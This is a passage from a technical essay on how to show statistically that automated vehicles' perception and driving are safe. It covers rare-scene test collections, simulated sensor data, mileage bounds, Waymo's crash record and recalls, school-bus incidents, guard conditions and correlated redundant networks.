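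A score on either collection depends on the curators' mix of scenes, so it does not estimate the failure rate on the road. Suppose a detector fails in 2% of roadworks scenes and 30% of accident scenes. The same detector has a failure rate of 16% on a collection with equal numbers of both and 4.8% on one with nine times as many roadworks scenes as accident scenes. If roadworks make up 1 in 1,000 scenes on the road and accidents 1 in a million, failures in these scenes add about 0.002 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

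Curators could make such estimates possible by reporting how many hours of random driving they searched and keeping every scene of a given kind. Others could then calculate exposure to that kind of scene. Curators would also need to check a random sample of the rejected clips. If they checked 3,000 of a million rejected clips and found no rare scene, they could be 95% confident that the search had missed at most about 1,000 such clips. Recordings that engineers had already filtered for interesting events would not be enough, because the number of hours before filtering would be missing.

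### Simulated and real sensor data

Some situations are too rare to collect enough recordings of them. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe lorries carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. They found fewer than five clips of such lorries in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They used these clips to adapt their simulator, which generates multi-camera video and matching lidar scans. They then trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus 500 simulated ones. The first detector found 1.0% of the 99 labelled boxes around tree-carrying lorries, and the second found 69.7%. The two detectors were about equally accurate on ordinary objects.

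This is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is limited. Because the lorries are so scarce, the 99 boxes probably show only a handful of them. Any overlap between the test clips and those used to adapt the simulator would also inflate the result. Cheng and colleagues do not report how well a detector performs when trained on many repeats of the few real clips, so it is unclear how much of the gain required simulation. Even the improved detector missed 30 of the 99 boxes.

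Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely their generated video resembles real video, using an AI model as the judge. The judge recognised the intended object in 95.4% of image sections from real video and 90.6% of those from generated video. When it compared an object with its reference picture, it accepted 87.0% of real objects and 62.7% of generated ones.

A gap of 4.8 percentage points in whether the object is recognisable would ruin a test of a good detector. If the simulator fails to draw a pedestrian but keeps the label, the test counts a miss when the detector correctly reports nothing. A detector that misses 1% of real pedestrians might then appear to miss about 6%. The test can also understate the miss rate if simulated pedestrians are easier to recognise than real ones. For lidar, a standard technique for making generated images follow their instructions systematically shifted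 the distances, so Cheng and colleagues used a different one.

These measurements compare the appearance of the images. To find out whether a simulated test predicts a detector's real errors, engineers would have to recreate real scenes in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Let $d$ be the share of scenes in which the detector succeeds on the simulated version but fails on the real one. Then

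$$r_{\text{real}} \le r_{\text{sim}} + d .$$

Showing with 95% confidence that $d$ is below 1% takes about 300 real scenes without such a disagreement. But if the detector made no errors on those 300 scenes, they would be enough to show that its real error rate is below 1% without any simulation. Simulation therefore saves little real data for certifying a low error rate in a rare situation, unless engineers assume that the gap measured on common scenes also applies to rare ones. That assumption is hardest to justify for objects the simulator has learned from a few clips.

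Simulated images can be useful even if they do not give the right error rate. If a detector misses a simulated lorry, engineers can stage a similar scene on a test track and see whether it misses a real one. They can also train the detector on simulated images and measure the benefit on real ones. A crash rate from simulated traffic can be valid for a vehicle that perceives its surroundings correctly, but engineers then need separate evidence of how often it does.

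## Crash records, driven distance and recalls

Vehicles on public roads encounter situations at their real frequency, so a crash record needs no simulator or importance weights. It also needs little labelling, because people can identify a crash without drawing boxes on images. But vehicles have to cover a long distance before an absence of crashes, especially fatal ones, is strong evidence of safety.

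### How far a fleet has to drive

The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. The rule of three gives this distance as 3 divided by the human rate.

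This calculation ignores everything engineers know about a vehicle before it goes on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this knowledge through a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible death rates. Few engineers could justify a complete prior, and when a test contains no deaths, the result depends heavily on it. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers therefore mainly state the probability $\theta$ that the death rate is at or below a target $\varepsilon$. The method then finds the prior consistent with this statement that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

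For a test without deaths, the worst prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at the target and the rest just above $p$, the rate that the engineers want to stay below. After $n$ miles, the confidence that the true rate is at most $p$ is then

$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta\, e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-np}} .$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for the distance gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 19 - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p - \varepsilon} .$$

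Let $p$ be the human death rate and the target a hundredth of it. Engineers who are 90% confident before road testing that a vehicle meets the target need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while those who are only 10% confident need 476 million.

The formula also shows that engineers who start out 95% confident need to drive no miles, so the reduction comes entirely from their prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by traditional methods. But a subsystem that brakes for obstacles still has to perceive them. Before a vehicle with learned perception has driven anywhere, it would be hard to justify 90% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers.

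Deaths during the test make the distances much longer. Zhao and colleagues give the miles needed to support two claims with 95% confidence:

| Method | 43 deaths, claimed rate 0.87 per 100 million miles | 1 death, claimed rate 0.41 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical formula from the RAND study | 5.0 billion | 0.24 billion |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 6.4 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 6.3 billion | 0.95 billion |
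| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 79 billion | 3.9 billion |

The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to very low ones. The first row is not comparable with the others because the RAND formula is for an easier problem, finding the distance needed to show that a fleet with the claimed rate is safer than human drivers. For the claims in the table, the exact binomial calculation gives almost the same distances as the uniform prior. The RAND formula is also unreliable for small counts. After one death in 240 million miles, the exact upper bound is about 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

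The distances in the last row also depend on the lowest death rate that current vehicle technology allows, which Zhao and colleagues assume is one in a quadrillion miles. Once deaths have occurred, the worst prior puts its 90% at this rate, where even one death is almost impossible, so it takes an enormous distance to outweigh the evidence from those deaths. If the lowest rate were one in a trillion miles, the 79 billion miles would fall to about 45 billion.

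In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) did a similar calculation for perception alone, using German traffic data for 2019 to estimate how many labelled camera frames a direct test would need.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
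| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Additional safety expected of machines | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the tolerated risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

The low estimate corresponds to 15 billion kilometres of driving. Labelling the frames would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. The high estimate is 15,000 times larger, mostly because of choices that Gottschalk and colleagues call ad hoc, such as how much safer than people a machine should be. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the number of frames by a factor of about 100, but even 15 billion labelled frames are far more than any existing collection contains. Gottschalk and colleagues also examine whether redundant subsystems could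 reduce the amount of labelled data needed.

All of these calculations assume that the risk per mile or per frame is constant. To meet this assumption, a fleet would have to run the same software on the same mix of roads, in the same weather and traffic, throughout the test. In practice, companies update their software every few weeks or months and expand into new cities.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much earlier miles count after a change. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to claim that it matches the human death rate, given 90% prior confidence that it does. The company then releases a new version. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million. If it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, so even a small doubt about an update can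 greatly weaken the evidence from earlier driving. The same figures apply to a move to another city.

### What robotaxis have recorded

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver to the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of these miles, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

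| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The first three pairs of counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals come from the exact Poisson calculation, which nearly matches Clopper–Pearson for rare events, and they do not include uncertainty in the human figure. The largest reduction is also the least precise because it is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

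The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. All the counts include crashes that somebody else caused.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, requires from operators of automated vehicles. The human benchmark comes from police reports and official estimates of the distance driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Police reports miss many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes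 is still about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries for underreporting.

The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes. This makes the comparison fair, because an average crash in the police data involves 1.8 vehicles, and a robotaxi company records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. Waymo also weights the human rates by where in each city its cars drive, since busy districts have more crashes. Without this adjustment, a fleet that drove mainly in city centres would look more dangerous than it is.

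The data on human driving still do not allow an adjustment for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with current traffic and not with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo answers part of this objection with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than all drivers. Robotaxis also sometimes travel with nobody inside who could be injured. Waymo points out that airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

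The top row of the table may undercount serious crashes. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it marks the severity as unknown when it cannot obtain a report in time. Only three serious crashes are known, so a few more among the unknown cases could matter. Two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%, which would still be large.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method in a series of peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The reviewers therefore assessed the method and the earlier data, not the figures above. Waymo publishes its counts, mileage and crash identifiers so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

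None of these objections comes close to explaining an 82% difference. Waymo's fleet has clearly had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the distance still too short for a significant result. Its category of serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal:

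| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get below the human rate of 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even with no fatal crashes, the fleet would not quite have driven far enough to show that it matches the human rate. With two fatal crashes, it would need about twice its current distance, assuming no more occurred. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate covers deaths on all kinds of road, while Waymo's count covers crashes on city streets.

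The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since deaths are usually a fairly stable fraction of serious crashes. But this inference depends on the fleet's rare failures resembling human ones. Speeding or drunk drivers cause many injuries for every death. If a car hit an obstacle at full speed because its detector missed it, the ratio of injuries to deaths might be quite different, and the fleet could have had too few such crashes for anyone to notice the difference yet.

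Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the claim that the software avoids mistakes typical of people, but the simulations can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, because every crash in the sample began with a human error.

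### Three recalls for particular situations

Crash statistics leave out errors that don't end in a crash. Recalls can reveal some of these errors, because a manufacturer has to tell NHTSA what is wrong and how it will fix it. Waymo filed three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026, each about a particular situation, and its filings describe what the cars did.

The earliest of these recalls concerned school buses. American drivers have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop sign swings out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on while the signals were still active. The software has a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it to make room.

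According to this account, the failure was in the car's decision-making, since the car had perceived the bus and begun to yield to it. The fault appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The rule about blocking was older and had not caused the problem before. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault, and it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

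The second recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, which TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places in San Antonio. An empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing without stopping, again a failure of decision. The filing doesn't give the software's estimate of the water's depth, so an error in that estimate may have contributed.

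As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Narrowing the domain is a sensible response to a situation that a vehicle cannot yet handle. It requires a forecast of where flooding will occur, but it reduces exposure without requiring any proof about the software.

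The third recall involved motorways. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs that closed a slip road and into planned roadworks, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs, and the Phoenix incidents are the only clear failure of perception in the three recalls. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. The filing attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the roadworks, so the fault may have been in decision-making, perception or both. The remedy, which reached all the affected cars by 29 June, improved recognition, changed the priorities and made a car slow down when it might be in roadworks.

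The five failures on one day and the seven on another are not independent events. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if one car fails at a closed slip road, the next will probably fail there too. As with video frames from a single drive, there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be, and their number is closer to the number of different roadworks than to the number of cars or miles.

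Waymo's crash comparison does not include these incidents. It covers only ordinary streets, because the company has driven too few miles on motorways for a statistical comparison.

Two of the three recalls fit the view of Wagner and colleagues that decisions limit automated driving more than perception does. But three recalls are a small sample, and filings are more likely to mention a perception failure when the car's own logs show it. If the software never registers a sign, a person has to notice that the sign was there.

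### School buses after the fix

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. A Waymo car had stopped for a bus at a junction, then driven around its front and along its side while students were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concludes that similar incidents had likely happened before, based on talks with Waymo and the fleet's roughly two million miles of driving a week.

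More evidence came from Austin, where all 519 of the district's school buses had cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By late November, the district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students board and leave the buses, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), but Waymo declined.

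The cameras provide useful evidence because they work independently of the cars' perception. If a car fails to recognise a stopped bus, its own log may show nothing unusual, but the camera on the bus still records the car driving past. Cities without such cameras may have had similar incidents that nobody counted.

The incidents continued after the software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate vehicles, described one from 12 January 2026 in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On a clear morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, an employee in Michigan, answered "No", and the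 car drove past the extended stop signs. Five vehicles that were not Waymo's also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

This failure differs from the one in the recall. The car's software had low confidence and referred the decision to a person, as a selective classifier is supposed to do, but the person gave the wrong answer. A guarantee on the model's own answers would not have covered this case. The error rate of the whole system also includes the errors of the people who handle the referred cases.

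On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed its software update in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The total number of incidents is confidential.

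Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards covers most of a school year, so even if the update halved the number of incidents per week, most of them could still have happened after it. The incidents after the update do show that it did not end the problem. Waymo's eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket.

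Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, disputes Waymo's explanation of the original fault. He writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, which is inconsistent with yielding first and then moving off. If he is right, some of the incidents may have been failures of perception after all. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it could show that it had solved the problem.

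He also compares the cars with human drivers. By January, the school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin, or 12 for every 100 cars. He puts the figure for human drivers at around 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because NHTSA's figures imply that a Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, several times as far as a typical private car. Per mile, the gap would be much smaller, though Waymo's rate would probably still be higher. A better comparison would divide the violations by the number of stopped buses each group of drivers met, but no such figures appear to be public.

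His objection to the use of past mileage is stronger. A new release introduced the school-bus fault after the fleet had driven 100 million miles, so those miles contained no information about it. Waymo replies to such concerns that most of its data comes from recent driving, and that dividing the miles between releases would leave too few for a statistical comparison. It relies on a separate review before each release to show that the new software is safe.

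Waymo is right about the statistics. At two million miles a week, the faulty release drove very roughly 15 million miles before the update. Even if it had no serious crashes over that distance, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that its serious-crash rate was below 0.2 per million miles, which is about the human benchmark. The crash record of a single release can therefore hardly show that it is safer than a human driver, let alone that it handles school buses properly. For the same reason, the combined record is little evidence about the release now on the road unless one trusts the review process, which approved the faulty release.

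### An average and a failure rate

Waymo mentioned both of its records in one statement when it announced the school-bus recall. As Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports, the company cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, and acknowledged that its cars' behaviour around buses had to improve. Both parts can be true, because they describe different quantities. For situation $k$, let $\lambda_k$ be the number of times per mile that a car meets it, $r_k$ the share of these encounters that the car handles wrongly, and $h_k$ the chance that a wrong response leads to a serious crash. The rate of serious crashes per mile is

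$$C = \sum_k \lambda_k\, r_k\, h_k .$$

The crash record estimates $C$. The complaints from Austin are about one particular $r_k$.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 causes a serious injury. If Waymo's cars had never stopped for a school bus in 271.3 million miles, they would have passed about 27,000 illegally and caused about three additional serious-injury crashes. Waymo's total would have been six instead of three, against 58 expected for human drivers, and the reduction would still have been 90%.

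Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles put the overall rate below 0.029 per million miles with 95% confidence. Under the $e/q$ rule, the rate in a situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 miles could still be as high as 290 per million miles, which is more than 1,000 times the human benchmark.

Koopman instead proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. This standard requires a conditional guarantee, which a company can at least test for the situations it can name.

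How the cars behave around school buses is fairly easy to test. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. At one encounter every 10,000 miles, the test would take 30 million miles, which a fleet that drives two million miles a week would cover in 15 weeks of term. Footage from cameras on the buses could provide a check on the result, and Waymo could repeat the test after each major software change. For a situation that a car meets once in 100 million kilometres, such as an overturned lorry in fog, the same test would take 300 billion kilometres.

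## Safety arguments that combine many uncertain percepts

Road tests take so long partly because engineers treat the vehicle as a single unit that either fails or does not. They can also examine which of its misperceptions are dangerous. A car that stops at a crossing for four pedestrians will still stop if its detector finds only three of them. If most misperceptions are similarly harmless, a vehicle's dangerous errors could be much rarer than its misperceptions.

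### Guard conditions

Fränzle has developed this idea with several co-authors in two papers with the main title *Safer Than Perception*, one by Fränzle, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) and the other by Fränzle and Hein (2024). Both are about guard conditions, which are logical tests that percepts must satisfy before a vehicle starts a risky manoeuvre.

One of the examples is a car that mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass. Its guard has four parts: an emergency vehicle is close behind, nobody is on the footpath ahead, no obstacle blocks the way there, and visibility is good enough to check the rest. If the guard is false or the evidence is unclear, the car does something safer instead. A false positive is a guard that comes out true when it should be false, which is dangerous. A false negative only costs the car an opportunity. (The prose definition in the 2024 paper swaps the two,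 but its calculations use them in the usual sense.)

The 2023 paper proves bounds on a guard's error rate from the error rates of its percepts. The bounds hold if the errors in different percepts are independent, given what is really on the road. If all four parts of the kerb guard are true and the car recognises each 95% of the time, it evaluates the whole guard as true $0.95^4$, or 81%, of the time.

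Joining conditions with "and" gives good protection against false positives only when several of them are false at once. Suppose a child is on the footpath and the guard's other three conditions are true. The guard then comes out wrongly true whenever the car misses the child and gets the other three right, which happens at $0.95^3$, or 86%, of the rate at which it misses the child. To be much safer than its percepts in this case, the car needs several separate chances to notice the child.

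An occupancy grid can provide the many percepts that a safety argument combines. The software divides the car's surroundings into cells and records the classifier's output for each one. A person or vehicle usually covers several cells, so one wrong cell does not necessarily change the guard.

### Wordings that differ only in their errors

Fränzle and Hein's main idea is that engineers can word the same guard in different ways. Let $\iota$ be a fact that always holds in the real world, and let $GT(\Phi)$ be the value that the guard $\Phi$ would have if every percept were correct. Two guards are world-equivalent if

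$$\iota \models \big(GT(\Phi) \Leftrightarrow GT(\Phi')\big),$$

which means that they agree in every situation where the fact holds. They can still disagree when some percepts are wrong, and this is what engineers can exploit.

Suppose the software checks 15 cells of road for flat obstacles. Obstacles that cover fewer than six cells don't matter because the car can steer around them within its lane or let them pass between its wheels. In reality, either no cells or at least six contain a relevant obstacle, so "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" are world-equivalent.

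Fränzle and Hein assume that the classifier reports 85% of the occupied cells correctly, gives a false alarm in 20% of the empty ones, and makes its errors independently. If the guard requires $k$ cells, its false-alarm rate on an empty road is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{15} \binom{15}{i}\, 0.2^i\, 0.8^{15-i} .$$

If an obstacle covers exactly six cells, the count includes correct reports from those six and false alarms from the other nine. The results are:

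| Cells required | False alarms on an empty road | Obstacles reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells instead of one cuts the guard's false alarms by a factor of 16, to less than a third of a single cell's rate. The guard then detects obstacles nearly as often as a single cell does.

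However, the 83.4% detection rate depends heavily on chance false alarms. The classifier reports all six occupied cells in only $0.85^6$, or 38%, of cases. In another 46%, it misses part of the obstacle, but false alarms in neighbouring cells bring the count to at least six. If the manufacturer installed a better classifier with no false alarms and left the threshold at six, detection would fall from 83% to 38%. The right threshold for that classifier would be one. Engineers therefore have to recalculate their guards whenever the perception software changes.

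The rewording also depends on the fact behind it being true. Suppose a steel beam covers only three cells but is high enough to damage the car. The one-cell guard reports it almost every time, but the six-cell guard only 34% of the time. An engineer who has never thought of such beams would have no reason to doubt that six cells is a safe requirement.

### Choosing a wording by integer programming

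Thresholds are only one way to reword a guard. Fränzle and Hein describe a general method for finding readings that perception can produce but that describe impossible situations. The guard's value for such a reading doesn't matter when perception is correct, so the engineer can choose it freely.

Suppose that real objects never occupy exactly one of three cells, and that the guard should be true when exactly two are occupied. If perception reports exactly one occupied cell, the report is wrong, and the engineer has to decide whether the guard should then be true. There are three such readings, one for each cell. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ correspond to these readings, with $x_i = 1$ if the reading makes the guard true and $x_i = 0$ otherwise.

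With the same error rates as before, an empty scene produces each of these readings with probability $0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.128$, and a reading of exactly two occupied cells with probability 0.096. Ignoring scenes in which all three cells are occupied, the false-positive rate is

$$\mathrm{fp} = 0.096 + 0.128\,(x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

If the three possible pairs of occupied cells are equally common, the true-positive rate is

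$$\mathrm{tp} = 0.629 + 0.0695\,(x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

Both tp and fp are linear in the choices, so a standard integer-programming solver can find the zeros and ones that maximise tp while keeping fp below a set limit. With a limit of 25%, the solver accepts one of the three readings, for a false-positive rate of 22% and a true-positive rate of 70%. With a limit of 5%, it finds no solution, because even the strictest wording has a false-positive rate of 9.6%. This proves that no rewording based on the same fact can meet the limit, so the percepts themselves have to improve.

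The full table of readings doubles in size with each added cell. It has 32,768 rows for 15 cells and about a million for 20, which is roughly the practical limit, though a 20-cell grid is still tiny. Fränzle and Hein shorten the calculation by grouping readings with the same numbers of misses and false alarms, which works if all cells have the same error rates. In 2024 they were still implementing the method and had no experimental results.

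### How close this comes to a safety target

Fränzle and Hein also consider a car that moves into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The guard for this maneuver requires an obstacle ahead and a clear oncoming lane. The dangerous error in checking the lane is to miss an oncoming vehicle, so the safest rule is to treat the lane as occupied if even one cell is reported occupied. If the table above also applies to this lane, that rule misses an oncoming car about 1.5 times in a million. But it treats the lane as occupied 96.5% of the time when it is empty, so the car could use only 3.5% of its opportunities to pass.

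The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) mentions $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. Suppose the car evaluates this guard ten times an hour while another car is approaching, and one in ten wrong decisions to pull out kills somebody. To meet that target, the guard may be wrongly true at most once in ten million evaluations.

If there is no real obstacle, the car pulls out only if it falsely detects one and also fails to detect the oncoming car. With the six-cell rule for obstacles, the probability of both errors is $0.061 \times 0.0000015$, or about 0.9 in ten million, which just meets the target. If the obstacle is real, only the guard's second part, the check for oncoming cars, can stop the car from pulling out, and the rate is about 13 in ten million.

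A finer grid should reduce both errors, and Fränzle and Hein expect the improvement to be exponential. If each of the 15 cells is split into four and the guard requires 24 occupied cells out of 60, false alarms fall from 6.1% to 0.03% and detection rises from 83% to about 92%. So under the independence assumption, guards built from quite poor percepts can come close to a demanding safety target.

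### Errors that occur together

Splitting a cell into four helps only if the quarters produce separate errors. The quarters show neighbouring parts of the same image, so a shadow that looks like an obstacle in one probably looks like one in the others. If all four quarters always share the same error, the count of occupied cells quadruples and the rates stay at 6.1% and 83%.

Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that errors in adjacent cells will be related and leave this for later work, but they expect qualitatively similar effects. That seems reasonable for isolated false alarms or objects that appear slightly out of place, but much less so for existence errors. When the software discards a low-scoring box around an overturned lorry, every cell that the lorry covers appears empty at once.

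Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 oncoming cars altogether. When it misses one, the lane looks just like an empty one. A guard tuned to permit overtaking in 90% of empty lanes will also permit it in about 90% of these cases. When a car is approaching, the guard is therefore wrongly true 9 times in 10,000, regardless of the number of cells. This is 9,000 times the target above.

The cell rates of 85% and 20% are also averages over the operational design domain. For an overturned lorry in fog, the classifier might report each occupied cell as occupied only 20% of the time, the same rate as for an empty cell. The six-cell guard would then report the lorry in 6.1% of cases, as often as it reports an obstacle on an empty road.

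Rewording a guard may still help in unfamiliar situations if the new wording relies on different percepts. For example, instead of "no obstacle detected in these cells", a guard could require that "lidar has measured the road surface in all of these cells". On a road with no hidden dips, the two are nearly equivalent, because a solid object blocks the sensor's view of the surface behind it. But the second does not require the software to recognise the object, so it also works for objects that were never in the training data. In thick fog, the lidar would measure too little of the road, so the guard would be false and the car would not pull out, even if the road were clear.

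This part of the approach could overcome the limits of sampling, because solid objects block laser light even if cars rarely meet them, as with an overturned lorry. Engineers still have to test how well the lidar measures the road. Wet surfaces can reflect the beam away, which may make the guard too cautious to be practical.

### Redundant channels

Another way to tolerate errors is to give the vehicle several complete perception channels, each of which can make it brake. Suppose two channels are independent and each fails with probability $p$. They fail together with probability $p^2$. To keep this below a tolerated rate $p_{\text{tol}}$, each channel only has to meet $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, which takes far less testing. With error-free tests and the allowed chance of a false bound $\alpha$ shared equally between the channels, each needs

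$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}}$$

trials. The low estimate by Gottschalk and colleagues of the distance needed for a direct test was 15 billion kilometres, for a tolerated rate of one perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. If two channels fail independently in each kilometre, each one may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, and testing both at 95% confidence takes about 520,000 kilometres in total. With three channels, the total falls to about 21,000.

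To allow for related failures, let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, which is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always fail together. From the definition of correlation,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1-p).$$

When $p$ is small, even a weak correlation makes the second term far larger than the first. The joint failure rate is then about $\rho p$, so the second channel reduces failures only by a factor of $1/\rho$, however good both channels are. The distances below are for the same target and separate tests of the two channels:

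| Correlation between failures | Total test distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 520,000 km |
| 0.01 | 370 million km |
| 0.25 | 9.2 billion km |
| 0.6 | 22 billion km |
| Direct test of both channels together | 15 billion km |

At a correlation of 0.6, testing the channels separately takes longer than testing the complete system, because each of the two channels has to be almost as reliable as the pair.

### How correlated neural networks are

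Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired small networks that classified handwritten letters or the photographs in CIFAR-10. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced these values to about 0.58 and 0.65. Using different network designs or different methods of setting the initial parameters made almost no further difference.

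On letters, each network in the most diverse pair was wrong about 10.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%. The second network therefore prevents only about four in ten of the first network's errors, even if the system always chooses the correct output when only one network is wrong.

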